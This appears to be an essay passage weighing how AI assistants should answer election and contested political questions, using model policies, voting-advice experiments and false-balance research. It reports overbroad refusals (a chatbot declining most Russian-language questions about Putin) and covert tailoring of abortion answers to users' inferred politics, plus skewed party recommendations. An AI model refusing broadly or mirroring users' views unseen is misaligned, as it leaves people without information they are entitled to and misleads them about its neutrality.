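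OpenAI's sample answers show how difficult this is. Its model reply on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy gives the benefits first, mostly as plain statements of what the revenue can do, and then the drawbacks, mostly as things that "may" happen or that opponents suggest. A reader who opposes the tax could reasonably object to this difference. In another sample, the user insists that the assistant pick a side, and OpenAI approves a reply that flips an imaginary coin and lands on "yes". A user who misses the joke would take the "yes" as a cue, even though it isn't based on any knowledge.

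The default is also easier to change than it sounds. A developer, meaning a company or person who builds a product on OpenAI's models, can instruct the assistant to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the person using the product may not know. ChatGPT itself has more protection. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats the company's commitment never to use system messages, its standing instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

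OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a new structure built on five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That fits the argument from independence of mind. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. But OpenAI changed some default behaviours, so details of the 2025 wording may no longer apply.

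Anthropic approaches the question more through its assistant's character. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company wants Claude to have good values and be good at its work, as a person can. On politics, Claude should by default act like a professional who deals with the public, giving balanced information and not volunteering opinions. Anthropic gave more detail in a November 2025 statement on political even-handedness. According to Roytburg's *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (2025), the company wants Claude to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". In its standing instructions, Anthropic tells Claude to use neutral terms, avoid persuasive rhetoric and be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test.

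The two companies differ on how much space each side should get. In its 2025 text, OpenAI asks for attention in proportion to how widely people accept a view and how well the evidence supports it, which is close to Ofcom's "due" impartiality. Anthropic asks for equal depth. The results might be much the same on Measure K, but a view with few supporters and weak evidence would get less room under OpenAI's wording. The companies also treat persuasion differently. OpenAI wants its assistant to comply when a user says that taxes are bad and asks it to change her mind. Roytburg reports that Anthropic has trained Claude to avoid swaying users on high-stakes political questions, though Claude should still be able to state the opposing case.

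Both companies have self-interested reasons to withhold a verdict. OpenAI lists maintaining its "license to operate" among the goals of the Model Spec, meaning that it wants to avoid legal and reputational harm. Timoneda points out that people can quote a direct answer on abortion as the company's own position. Anthropic published its statement while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" and had barred federal agencies from buying systems it considered ideological. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* describes the company's training as bringing Claude into line with current political demands. As evidence, it cites a trained line about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". That line would be fair in an account of what conservatives believe, but slanted as the assistant's own judgement. Anthropic says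 that it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before the ban, so political pressure may explain the timing of the statement better than it explains the policy. A rule that serves a company's interests can also be good for its users.

Google has put less in writing. Timoneda names OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's statement as the two most explicit public texts. Google's best-known rule dates from the 2024 elections, when it restricted the election questions its chatbot would answer and directed users to Google Search instead. Gemini's refusal to list candidates in NPR's 2026 test is consistent with that rule. Google also has an interest here, because it sent users to its own product. A user who goes there today may still get an AI answer, in a summary above the search results.

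### Refusing election questions altogether

Google's 2024 rule is a stricter version of this view. The assistant declines election questions and directs the user to an official source. The main argument for the rule is accuracy. A voter who gets the wrong deadline may lose her chance to vote, and the *Washington Post* found that chatbots often put addresses in the wrong congressional district. An election office has the correct list of candidates and is accountable for mistakes in it.

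How much a refusal hurts the user depends on what she wanted to know. A link to the election office is probably the best answer to a question about where to vote. But if she asked what Measure K would do, the office may have only the legal text. California sends voters a guide with an analysis of each state measure and arguments from both sides, but a voter elsewhere may have to assemble all this herself, and most won't. The concern about deadlines also doesn't justify refusing so broadly, since an assistant can link to the election office for the date and still explain the measure.

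Broad refusals can also be uneven. Timoneda cites an audit by Urman and Makhortykh (2025) in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19% of those asked in English. The people who most needed an independent account of Putin were probably asking in Russian, so they were more likely to be refused.

In its 2025 text, OpenAI objects to this kind of silence, calling a refusal to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo. The objection is convincing for OpenAI's own example, the Tiananmen Square massacre, where silence helps a government that censors the subject. It is weaker for Measure K, because both campaigns are free to speak and a refusal doesn't obviously help the side that wants to leave rents uncapped.

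### Users who need more than a description

Keeping back a verdict seems to fail the people who most need help. A well-informed voter can weigh two opposing cases, but Dana may not know whether rent caps reduce building. If one campaign claims that they do and the other denies it, she still won't know after reading both. The assistant's verdict is the one cue she could use without further study.

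An assistant that withholds a verdict can still give her more than the arguments on each side. It can tell her who supports and funds each campaign, and which choice follows from which priority. If she cares most about current tenants staying in their homes, she has more reason to support the cap. If she cares most about people who are still looking for a flat, she should give more weight to the risk that the cap will reduce new building. She still has to decide how to vote, but she can now do so by choosing between priorities rather than by settling a technical dispute.

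Describing the sides works less well for obscure local offices, where there may be no known backers to report and no clear link between a priority and a candidate. A good verdict would help voters most in these contests, but the assistant is also likely to know least about them. The case for withholding a verdict is therefore strong while assistants make many errors about local ballots, and it will weaken as they make fewer.

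### Deciding what is contested

Someone must decide which questions are contested before an assistant can be reticent about them. Timoneda notes that developers who write such rules must determine which questions have a right answer and whose views deserve a hearing. OpenAI's exception for human rights shows why this is difficult. Many opponents of abortion regard it as a grave violation of the right to life, and many supporters of legal abortion regard a ban as a grave violation of a woman's rights. An assistant that treats the question as open rejects both groups' claim that it is settled.

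The objection is stronger when applied to slavery. Informed Americans disagreed about it in 1850, so an assistant built on this view then would have described both sides and given no verdict. OpenAI concedes a milder version of the point, that its assistant may stay neutral on topics some people consider morally wrong.

Rival views also face this problem to some degree, because an assistant that gives verdicts must decide when it is entitled to give one. Defenders of reticence can argue that the two possible mistakes have different effects. If an assistant treats a settled question as open, the user still sees the evidence and arguments, though she may come away with a false impression of balance. If it treats an open question as settled, it supports one side in its answers to millions of people. Defenders can also reduce the number of hard cases by separating questions of fact from questions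 of value. The assistant can report what researchers have found about how much rent caps discourage building, but whether protecting tenants justifies that effect depends on values. This separation would not have helped with slavery in 1850, however, because that dispute was fundamentally about values, and one side was wrong.

Local knowledge matters too, since a phrase that sounds neutral to an outsider may not be. In his study, Timoneda scored the answer that Catalonia's status should be resolved "within the constitutional framework" as leaning towards the unionists. Spain's constitution declares the country indivisible, so the phrase nearly rules out independence.

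### What silence conveys

An assistant conveys something to the user even when it gives no verdict. Timoneda calls this transmission, and the term covers how an assistant frames a refusal and what it later says about related questions. If an assistant declines to say whether abortion should be legal but then, when asked about a court ruling on it, describes the ruling as a setback for women's rights, the user could easily work out the answer to her first question.

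An assistant that withholds its verdict can reduce misunderstanding by explaining why. It might say, for example, that people disagree about abortion because of their values and that it doesn't take sides on such questions for anyone. The user then has less reason to think that the subject is improper or that the assistant is hiding an answer. Withholding a verdict still implies that informed people disagree, which is true when the question is really contested.

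The explanation is honest only if the assistant declines for everyone. Timoneda observes that neither the Model Spec in force in early July 2026 nor Anthropic's statement specifies how to treat a user whose politics the assistant has inferred. But OpenAI's account from March 2026 classes objectivity among the defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, which implies that the assistant should stay objective with a user who merely mentions that she goes to church or owns a gun. In Timoneda's experiment, OpenAI's model still adapted its answers on abortion to the user's views, and a user can't discover this from her own conversation.

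## Second view: advise from the user's own values

On the second view, an assistant should not give every user the same account of a contested question, as a reticent assistant should, but fit its answer to the user's values, because people who want different things have reason to vote differently. When Dana asks how to vote on Measure K, the assistant should find out what matters to her, work out which vote serves those aims, and tell her. It defers to her on every question of value, so it adds no politics of its own. Its recommendation to Dana should differ from its recommendation to her landlord, but it should give them the same facts about what the rent cap would do, since bending the facts to suit each of them would be mirroring.

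Lawyers and financial advisers work in a similar way. A lawyer will take a client even if other people want the opposite result, and a financial adviser asks how much risk a saver will accept before suggesting a fund. Neither has to share the client's aims. Defenders of this view see no reason to give voters less help.

The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a voter called Taylor who consulted Claude before the 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude first linked to voter guides and described each race in detail, as the first view recommends. But Taylor already wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two places, and she couldn't tell which of his rivals to support. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. Balanced descriptions of the two candidates would not have answered her question.

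Defenders of this view can also reply to the argument from scale. If the assistant advises each voter from her own aims, the votes it changes should divide roughly as those aims do, instead of all going the same way. In Lupia's model, such an assistant would have a c close to one for every listener, because its only aims are the listener's. The remaining doubt is about k, or whether the assistant knows which option serves her best.

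### Voting advice applications

Voting advice applications offered this kind of help long before chatbots. These websites compare a voter's answers on policy with the positions of parties or candidates and rank the matches. The Dutch StemWijzer began in the late 1980s as a paper-and-pencil test. In Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, one of the most widely used, users agree, disagree or stay neutral on a series of short political statements, mark those that should count double, and see how closely each party matches their answers. Switzerland has Smartvote, and Vote Compass has operated in Canada, Australia and the United States.

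These sites seem to affect how people vote. *The "opinion matching effect" (OME)*, a paper on matching quizzes as a means of influence, cites a study in which 40% of Dutch voters used one in the 2006 national election. That study found a modest effect on turnout and a substantial effect on party choice, especially among undecided voters. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies, with more than 70,000 users in nine countries, that found significant effects on turnout and vote choice and modest gains in knowledge. The turnout findings deserve some caution because people who seek out a political quiz are probably keener to vote than those who don't, so any study that merely compares users with non-users will tend to exaggerate the quiz's effect.

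*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) reviews research showing that the people who use these sites most are young, highly educated and very interested in politics. Growth in the number of users has hardly changed this, so the sites mostly reach the voters who need them least. Atkinson and Saproza expect general assistants to reach a wider public, because people already have them on their phones and can describe their concerns in ordinary language instead of clicking through a long questionnaire.

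### How the matching works

Most matching methods measure how far a voter stands from each party and give more weight to the issues she cares about. Atkinson and Saproza use a standard version, in which a voter's congruence with party j is

−Σᵢ wᵢ · |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|.

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position on it, and wᵢ is how important the issue is to her. The sum runs over all the issues. A voter who agrees with a party on everything scores zero, and each disagreement makes the score more negative.

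A voter might give her positions on taxes, immigration and climate on scales from 1 to 11, and rate the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The tax scale runs from more social services and higher taxes (1) to lower taxes and fewer services (11). The immigration scale runs from making immigration easier (1) to restricting it (11). The climate scale runs from putting the fight against climate change first (1) to putting economic growth first (11).

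| Issue | Voter | Importance | Party A | Party B | Weighted distance to A | Weighted distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Immigration | 9 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Climate | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Congruence | | | | | −19 | −51 |

Party A is the better match by a wide margin. Now suppose she cares mainly about immigration, so the weights are 1, 5 and 1. Her score becomes −(1 + 25 + 1) = −27 with party A and −(5 + 5 + 6) = −16 with party B. The advice changes to party B, although she hasn't changed her opinion on anything.

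The weights can change which party is the better match only because each party is closer to her on some issue. If party A were closer on all three, no set of weights could make B the better match. The advice is therefore most sensitive to the weights for voters whose opinions don't line up with any one party, and these voters are also the most likely to want advice.

### Gemini as a voting adviser

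Atkinson and Saproza tested how well a general-purpose model does the same job. They used a survey taken after Germany's 2025 federal election, in which 6,022 people who had voted gave their positions on the three issues in the table and said how important each one was. The researchers gave these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but not each person's age, class or party, and told it to name the one party each person should vote for. They compared its choice with the party the person had voted for and with the choice of an "expert model", which applies the formula above to party positions estimated by political scientists and picks the party with the best score.

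For just over half the voters, Gemini named a party closer to them on the three issues than the one they had chosen. For just over a third it named the same party, and for about 12% one that was further away. The average gain was 7.84 points, about as much as a voter would gain from a party one and a half steps closer to her on an issue of the highest importance. Gemini agreed with the expert model for just under 70% of voters.

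The gains were larger for people who know less about politics. Atkinson and Saproza estimate that the gain was 43% higher for people with the least political interest than for those with the most, and 32% higher for people with the least formal education than for those with the most. Lau and Redlawsk found the opposite for older shortcuts, perhaps because using them requires some political knowledge, whereas a personal recommendation is already based on the voter's views.

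However, the formula in this test counts only the three issues that Gemini received, while voters also care about pensions, the honesty of candidates and which parties might govern together. A person who agrees with a party on all three issues but distrusts its leaders has good reason to vote for another, and the formula would score her vote as a mistake. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge this and treat the comparison with actual votes as only a first test.

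The comparison with the expert model is fairer, because both methods used the same answers. It also shows a clear skew toward the far-right AfD, which Gemini recommended to 29% of the voters, compared with 19 to 20% under the expert model and just under 15% who reported voting for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% under the expert model. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert model matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. So, judged by the expert model, Gemini usually chose the correct side of politics but often the wrong party.

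People who hold the second view can't object to AfD recommendations as such. The expert model matches about one voter in five with the party, and an assistant that steered those voters to other parties would be adding its own politics. The problem is the extra ten points, which would mean 5,000 mistaken recommendations for a single party if 50,000 people asked for advice. This can happen without anyone intending it, so the reply to the argument from scale works only if the assistant's errors don't all favor the same side.

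Atkinson and Saproza suggest several causes but cannot decide among them. The AfD has attracted a lot of coverage and may appear more often in the training data. Gemini may place the CDU/CSU at a more moderate position on immigration than the experts do, which would push voters who want less immigration towards the AfD. Or Gemini may be matching voters to parties by direction instead of distance. Some theories of voting assume that people prefer a party that is firmly on their side of an issue to one that is merely close to them. Suppose a voter stands at 8 on immigration, one party at 7 and another at 11, on a scale with a midpoint of 6. The party at 7 is nearer, but a directional rule multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint by each party's, so it favours the party at 11 (2 × 5 = 10) over the party at 7 (2 × 1 = 2).

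When the researchers reran the whole test, 85% of voters got the same party as before. Each party's total was almost identical, so the skew was not due to chance in a single run. But the advice is rather unstable for individuals, since about one in seven would get a different party by asking twice, while a Wahl-O-Mat user who gives the same answers always gets the same result.

The setup was also quite different from ordinary use. Gemini received the voters in tables of twenty, so it may have compared them with one another, and it had to name exactly one party for each. Real users seldom rate their opinions from 1 to 11, and their earlier conversations may affect the answer. Other models might lean differently.

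### Chatbots in the Dutch and Danish elections

A Dutch test a year earlier found a similar problem with different chatbots. Before the October 2025 election, the country's data protection authority used statements from two established voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to build voter profiles that matched particular parties' positions. It then asked four well-known chatbots to name the three best parties for each profile (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026).

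Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25%. The authority calls this a vacuum cleaner effect, because one party draws in the progressive profiles and another the conservative ones, while the centre almost disappears.

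The chatbots almost never put the Christian democratic CDA or three smaller parties first, even for profiles that matched one of those parties exactly. This is more damaging than the large share for two parties, which would not prove much if many of the profiles belonged to those two. The chatbots would probably have advised a user who agreed with the CDA on every statement to vote for another party. These profiles came from real voting aids, so the use of only three broad issues can't explain the result, as it might in Germany. The chatbots are now more than a year old, but Atkinson and Saproza's result suggests that newer ones have the same problem.

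The skew doesn't always favour the ends of the spectrum. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave several widely used models a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 general election. The models came out in the centre or to the left of it, and all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. This need not conflict with the German result, because the candidate test measures a model's own answers to political questions, while Atkinson and Saproza had Gemini match other people's answers to parties. A model could lean left in its own answers and still send conservative voters too far to the right.

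Local elections leave even more room for error. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, several people published online voting aids built on language models, and some of the aids recommended parties that did not exist. *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026) is a written parliamentary exchange about the case. In it, Heerma, the interior minister, reported that one of the sites ran on Claude and that its creator had since taken it offline. He judged that even very strict instructions don't make such sites' answers reliable.

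### A guide tied to a vetted source

An assistant may do better if it draws its facts from a source people have checked. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide for the 2024 election that used data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site on American elections. The researchers tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Some used the guide, and a comparison group used their preferred source of election information.

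People who used the guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party's supporters, and the candidates they chose agreed more closely with their own policy preferences. Atkinson and Saproza calculated this last kind of benefit for German voters. The result here is stronger evidence that such tools can help, because it comes from people who used one and then made a choice.

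The experiment is weaker evidence for giving recommendations. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes the tool as a chatbot for voter information, so people may have found better matches because they learned where the candidates stood and then decided for themselves. A defender of reticence could therefore cite the same result. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of Ballotpedia's data, and it measured intentions, not votes. The same team plans to test an assistant that works alongside a voter's actual ballot, and to compare it with leading general models on accuracy, neutrality and the kinds of election questions each will answer.

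### Choosing the issues and the weights

Even a perfectly accurate match depends on decisions someone has to make before the voter answers any questions. If every question counts equally and each issue gets one question, the voter in the table scores −7 with party A and −12 with party B. The editors could change her match just by asking about immigration more often. They could replace the single immigration question with three, on border checks, asylum and family visas. If she and both parties hold the same positions on each as they did on the original, her score falls to −17 with A and −14 with B, so the advice switches from A to B.

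*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) cites research on the Swiss voting advice tool Smartvote in which seemingly small choices about the questions, their weights and how to measure the distance between voters and candidates substantially changed the recommendations. Candidates can also misreport their positions to match more voters.

A conversation with an assistant could partly solve the problem, because the user can say at the start which issues matter to her instead of accepting an editor's list. Atkinson and Saproza count this as an advantage over the older sites. But people tend to name whatever has been in the news, which campaigns work hard to influence. The assistant also has to turn "I'm worried about crime" into a position on some scale, and a voter who says this might want either more police or more youth clubs.

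A better reply is to tell the voter how much her match depends on which issues she cares about most. In the first example, the assistant could say that party A suits her if she cares mostly about taxes or climate, and party B if she cares mostly about immigration. This brings the second view close to the first, which also lets an assistant explain which choice follows from which priority. The two views still differ on whether the assistant should name a party once she has given her priorities. Someone who has explained them and asked for a name might reasonably find it odd if the assistant didn't give one.

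### When the conversation shapes the values

The view assumes that the user has aims before she asks for advice. Many people do, as Taylor did, but Zu found that only a small minority of political exchanges with chatbots contained an explicit opinion. A person who has never thought about trading taxes against services will still give a number if asked, and might give a different one if the question were worded differently.

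In Dana's case, the advice could easily depend on which of her values the assistant asks about. If it asks whether she wants to stay in her home, she will say yes, and the advice will probably be to vote for the cap. She will also say yes if it asks whether she wants her younger sister to be able to find a flat in the city, but then the advice may be to vote against it. Both are fair questions about her own values, so an assistant could sway her without stating any opinion. A sycophantic model may also mistake a passing remark for a settled conviction and base its advice on that.

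*The role of vote advice application in direct-democratic opinion formation*, a Swiss experiment, distinguishes two effects that voting advice applications may have on a voter. A persuasive effect changes how she intends to vote by giving her new information about her own position. An intensifying effect confirms what she already thought and encourages her to act on it. Advice that only strengthens an existing preference still starts from the user's values, but advice that creates a new one may not.

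Defenders can answer that all advisers, including friends, teachers and campaigners, shape what people want by asking about it, and that a voter who learns something about herself from a good question hasn't been wronged. They can ask the assistant to raise the considerations on both sides before it recommends anything, and to repeat the voter's aims back to her so that she can correct them. The older sites still have the advantage that everyone gets the same published questions, so critics can complain about a loaded one. An assistant may ask each user different questions that nobody else sees.

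Some users seem aware of the danger. In interviews for *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a prototype voting advice chatbot agreed that such a tool should only help voters begin their preparation. One called a chatbot "very risky if it's the only knowledge medium".

### Advice that nobody can trace

The Dutch authority's other complaint was that nobody can tell why a chatbot recommends a particular party. Voters, researchers and journalists can check the method of an ordinary voting aid, but a language model has no published method, and the reasons it gives for a recommendation may not be what produced it. Atkinson and Saproza measured the tilt towards the AfD but could not explain it. They warn that, at worst, a company could use such advice to nudge voters towards the parties it prefers while appearing neutral. Outsiders could try something similar by publishing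 material designed to influence assistants' answers.

One reply is that voters can't inspect a well-informed friend's mind either, and that they can judge an adviser by results. Researchers can give an assistant thousands of profiles and count its mistakes, which nobody can do with a friend. Such tests are valuable, but they measure averages, so a particular voter could not learn from them whether she was among the roughly 30% for whom Gemini differed from the expert model.

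A stronger reply is to change the design so that the model doesn't do the matching, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The model could talk with the voter, turn her answers into positions and weights, show her those numbers, and pass them to a published formula that uses published party positions. She could correct any number that misrepresents her, and anyone could repeat the calculation. The model would still use its judgement to turn her words into numbers, but she is the person best placed to check that step.

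Two German tools, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, partly take this approach. They look up passages in the parties' election programmes and have a language model answer from them, so that a user can trace a claim to its source. WAHLWEISE's developers promise that its AI "has no personal opinion". *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) compares the tools with the Wahl-O-Mat and urges caution about such promises. Even if the passages are genuine, the model still selects and summarizes them. One participant in the interviews about the prototype chatbot suggested independent audits to assess a tool's neutrality.

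### From aims to votes

Matching a voter with a party is the easiest case for this view, because it only compares what she wants with what the parties say they want. Other advice depends on facts about the world. To keep Pratt out of the top two, Taylor needed to vote for whichever rival was closest to him in the race for the second spot. If Bass was safely ahead, a vote for Raman would have done more to keep him out. Both women advanced and Pratt lost, so the advice did Taylor no harm, but whether it was good depended on the state of the race, not on her values.

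Ballot measures are harder still, since even careful researchers may disagree about what a measure would do. If Dana wants to stay in her own flat, the case for voting yes is fairly simple. But if she wants lower rents across the city, the right advice depends on how much a rent cap would discourage building, and the assistant can't learn that from her values.

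## Third view: say what the evidence supports, whichever side it favours

Whether a rent cap discourages building is a question of fact, so Dana can't answer it from her values. On the third view, an assistant should tell her what researchers have found and how sure they are, even if the answer helps one of the campaigns. If nearly all researchers agree, the assistant should say so plainly.

Defenders of this view argue that people have to take a lot on trust, since few can check for themselves whether a vaccine is safe or an election count was honest. An assistant can summarize more research in a minute than a person could read in a year. If it then treats a settled question as open, it misleads people about what is known and benefits the side that is wrong. Defenders also argue that a party's objection is not enough to make a factual question contested, because any party could then reopen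 any question by rejecting the answer.

OpenAI accepted part of this view in its 2025 Model Spec, where it asked the assistant to follow the evidence on factual questions. Supporters of the third view also want the assistant to bring up a finding whenever the user's question depends on it, and to draw the conclusion if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a user who wants to cut carbon emissions cheaply asks whether to support a carbon tax or stricter fuel-economy rules for cars. Supporters would want the assistant to reply that economists overwhelmingly expect the tax to cost less.

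### What false balance does

False balance means presenting two sides as evenly matched when the evidence strongly favours one of them. A broadcaster does this by pairing a climate scientist with someone who denies that people are warming the planet. One possible remedy is to keep both speakers but tell the audience how many experts agree with each. Koehler (2016) tested this remedy in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*

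In one experiment, Koehler showed each of 393 Americans how a panel of leading economists had responded to one of the four statements below. Some saw only the percentages, while others also read a short comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
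| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

The comments made people worse at telling the near-unanimous questions from the divided ones. Most of the change came from the questions about the carbon tax and taxis, where people who read the comments perceived much less agreement among economists than other participants. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. They could all see the exact percentages, so an assistant can't assume that a line about expert opinion will correct the impression left by two evenly matched paragraphs.

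The order of the comments also made some difference. Readers rated the economists' agreement as a basis for policy at 3.25 out of 5 when the supporting comment came first, and 2.87 when it came second. An assistant that describes two sides also has to put one of them first.

Koehler measured what people thought the experts believed, but it is less clear how much that impression affects people's own beliefs. *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (Northwestern University, 2022) describes research in which false balance led audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. But *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a reanalysis of an experiment on climate messages, suggests that correcting people's impression of what scientists believe may have little effect. Beliefs about the climate and support for action did not differ significantly between people who read that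 scientists agree about climate change and people who did not.

### Two rules for due weight

If equal space can mislead, an assistant needs another way to decide how much space each view gets. Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to represent each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. A view's popularity with the public doesn't count, and a view with almost no support in those sources gets no space in a general article, so Wikipedia's article on the Earth doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth.

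The BBC's *Impartiality* guidelines also reject giving every view equal weight and warn staff against "false equivalence". A view may get less prominence because it has less support, departs from the prevailing consensus or has weaker evidence. But the BBC tells staff to reflect the different political cultures of the United Kingdom, so a view can get airtime because many people in Scotland hold it.

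The two rules differ on a claim that many voters believe and researchers reject. An editor who follows Wikipedia's rule gives the claim little space, but a broadcaster may interview a politician who makes it, as long as someone challenges it. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes complaints about a BBC interview in which the guest cited "experts" to claim that the world's average temperature had slightly declined over ten years. The BBC accepted that the interview had fallen short of its guidelines and published a report identifying inaccuracies. In 2018, the BBC told staff that "you do not need a 'denier' to balance the debate", according to Carbon Brief's *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*.

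An assistant could reasonably use Wikipedia's rule for facts and something closer to the BBC's for values. Many people believing that rent caps increase building is not evidence that they do. But reliable sources can't establish that current tenants matter more than people still looking for a flat, so if an assistant describes that dispute, it makes sense to give the most space to widely held positions.

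### Working through the minimum wage

To follow both rules, an assistant has to separate the factual parts of a political question from the rest. For example, whether the government should raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many workers would get a raise, how many would lose their jobs, and what would happen to prices and poverty, all of which researchers can study. It also depends on how to weigh these effects against each other, which researchers can't settle.

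The evidence on whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment is mixed. In a 1994 study, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had just raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania. They found no loss of jobs. Cengiz and colleagues (2019) examined 138 state minimum-wage increases in the US and found that the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the next five years. But Neumark and Shirley (2022) reviewed the American research published since 1992 and reported that about 79% of the studies' preferred estimates pointed to job losses. Economists disagree partly about which places make a fair comparison, and partly about whether to look at all low-wage workers or at groups such as teenagers. The size of the increase also matters, so findings about a small increase may not apply to a large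 one.

The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the United States Congress, estimated in 2021 that a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour would lift 0.9 million people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. Two voters can accept both figures and still disagree about the plan, even if they care only about these two effects. A voter who thinks losing a job is as bad as being in poverty should oppose it, because more people would lose jobs than leave poverty. A voter who thinks losing a job is half as bad should support it, because the 1.4 million lost jobs then count as 0.7 million. The two effects balance if losing a job is about 64% as bad as being in poverty. This calculation is crude, because it leaves out price rises and the millions of workers who would keep their jobs at higher pay.

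The voter also learns from the exercise which facts matter to her decision. If job losses are close to zero, as Card and Krueger's result suggests, she should support the plan under either weight. An assistant that holds the third view should give her this range and explain why economists disagree about it. It should correct her if she believes every study finds large job losses, or that none does. But it has no research to cite for choosing a weight of 0.5 or 1, so it should leave that choice to her.

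### Dialogues that corrected false beliefs

If telling people that experts agree does little, giving them the evidence may do more. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, using facts that addressed their reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims that they checked as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

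In 2026, *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In the corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released that September, the main sample falls from 2,190 believers to 2,044, and the effect remains about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reports that he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

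The same researchers have since tried to find out which part of the dialogue lowers belief. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) randomly assigned 1,290 believers to different versions of it. The table shows how far belief fell in the main versions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
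| The researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its answers short | 13.8 |
| The AI could not use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the ban on facts and arguments made a clear difference. The experiment could reliably detect gaps of about six or seven points, so tone or trust may still have a smaller effect. In a second experiment, with the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue, 11.8 after a single message written for the participant, and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. About 23% of those who began the dialogue on the believing side of the scale ended on the disbelieving side, so most still leaned towards the theory.

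The evidence seems to matter more than who presents it. In Boissin, Costello and colleagues' *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), belief fell by a similar amount whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

Dialogues with an AI can also change beliefs closer to party politics. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), they reduced belief in fraud claims about the 2020 election among 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed such claims. It made no significant difference whether the AI tailored its arguments to the participants' information or to their values. A conversation may not be necessary, since *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports lasting gains from a large amount of accurate, balanced information. Rand's *AI dialogues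 reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* reports an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. A dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered that belief and made participants who had disliked Jews somewhat more favourable towards them.

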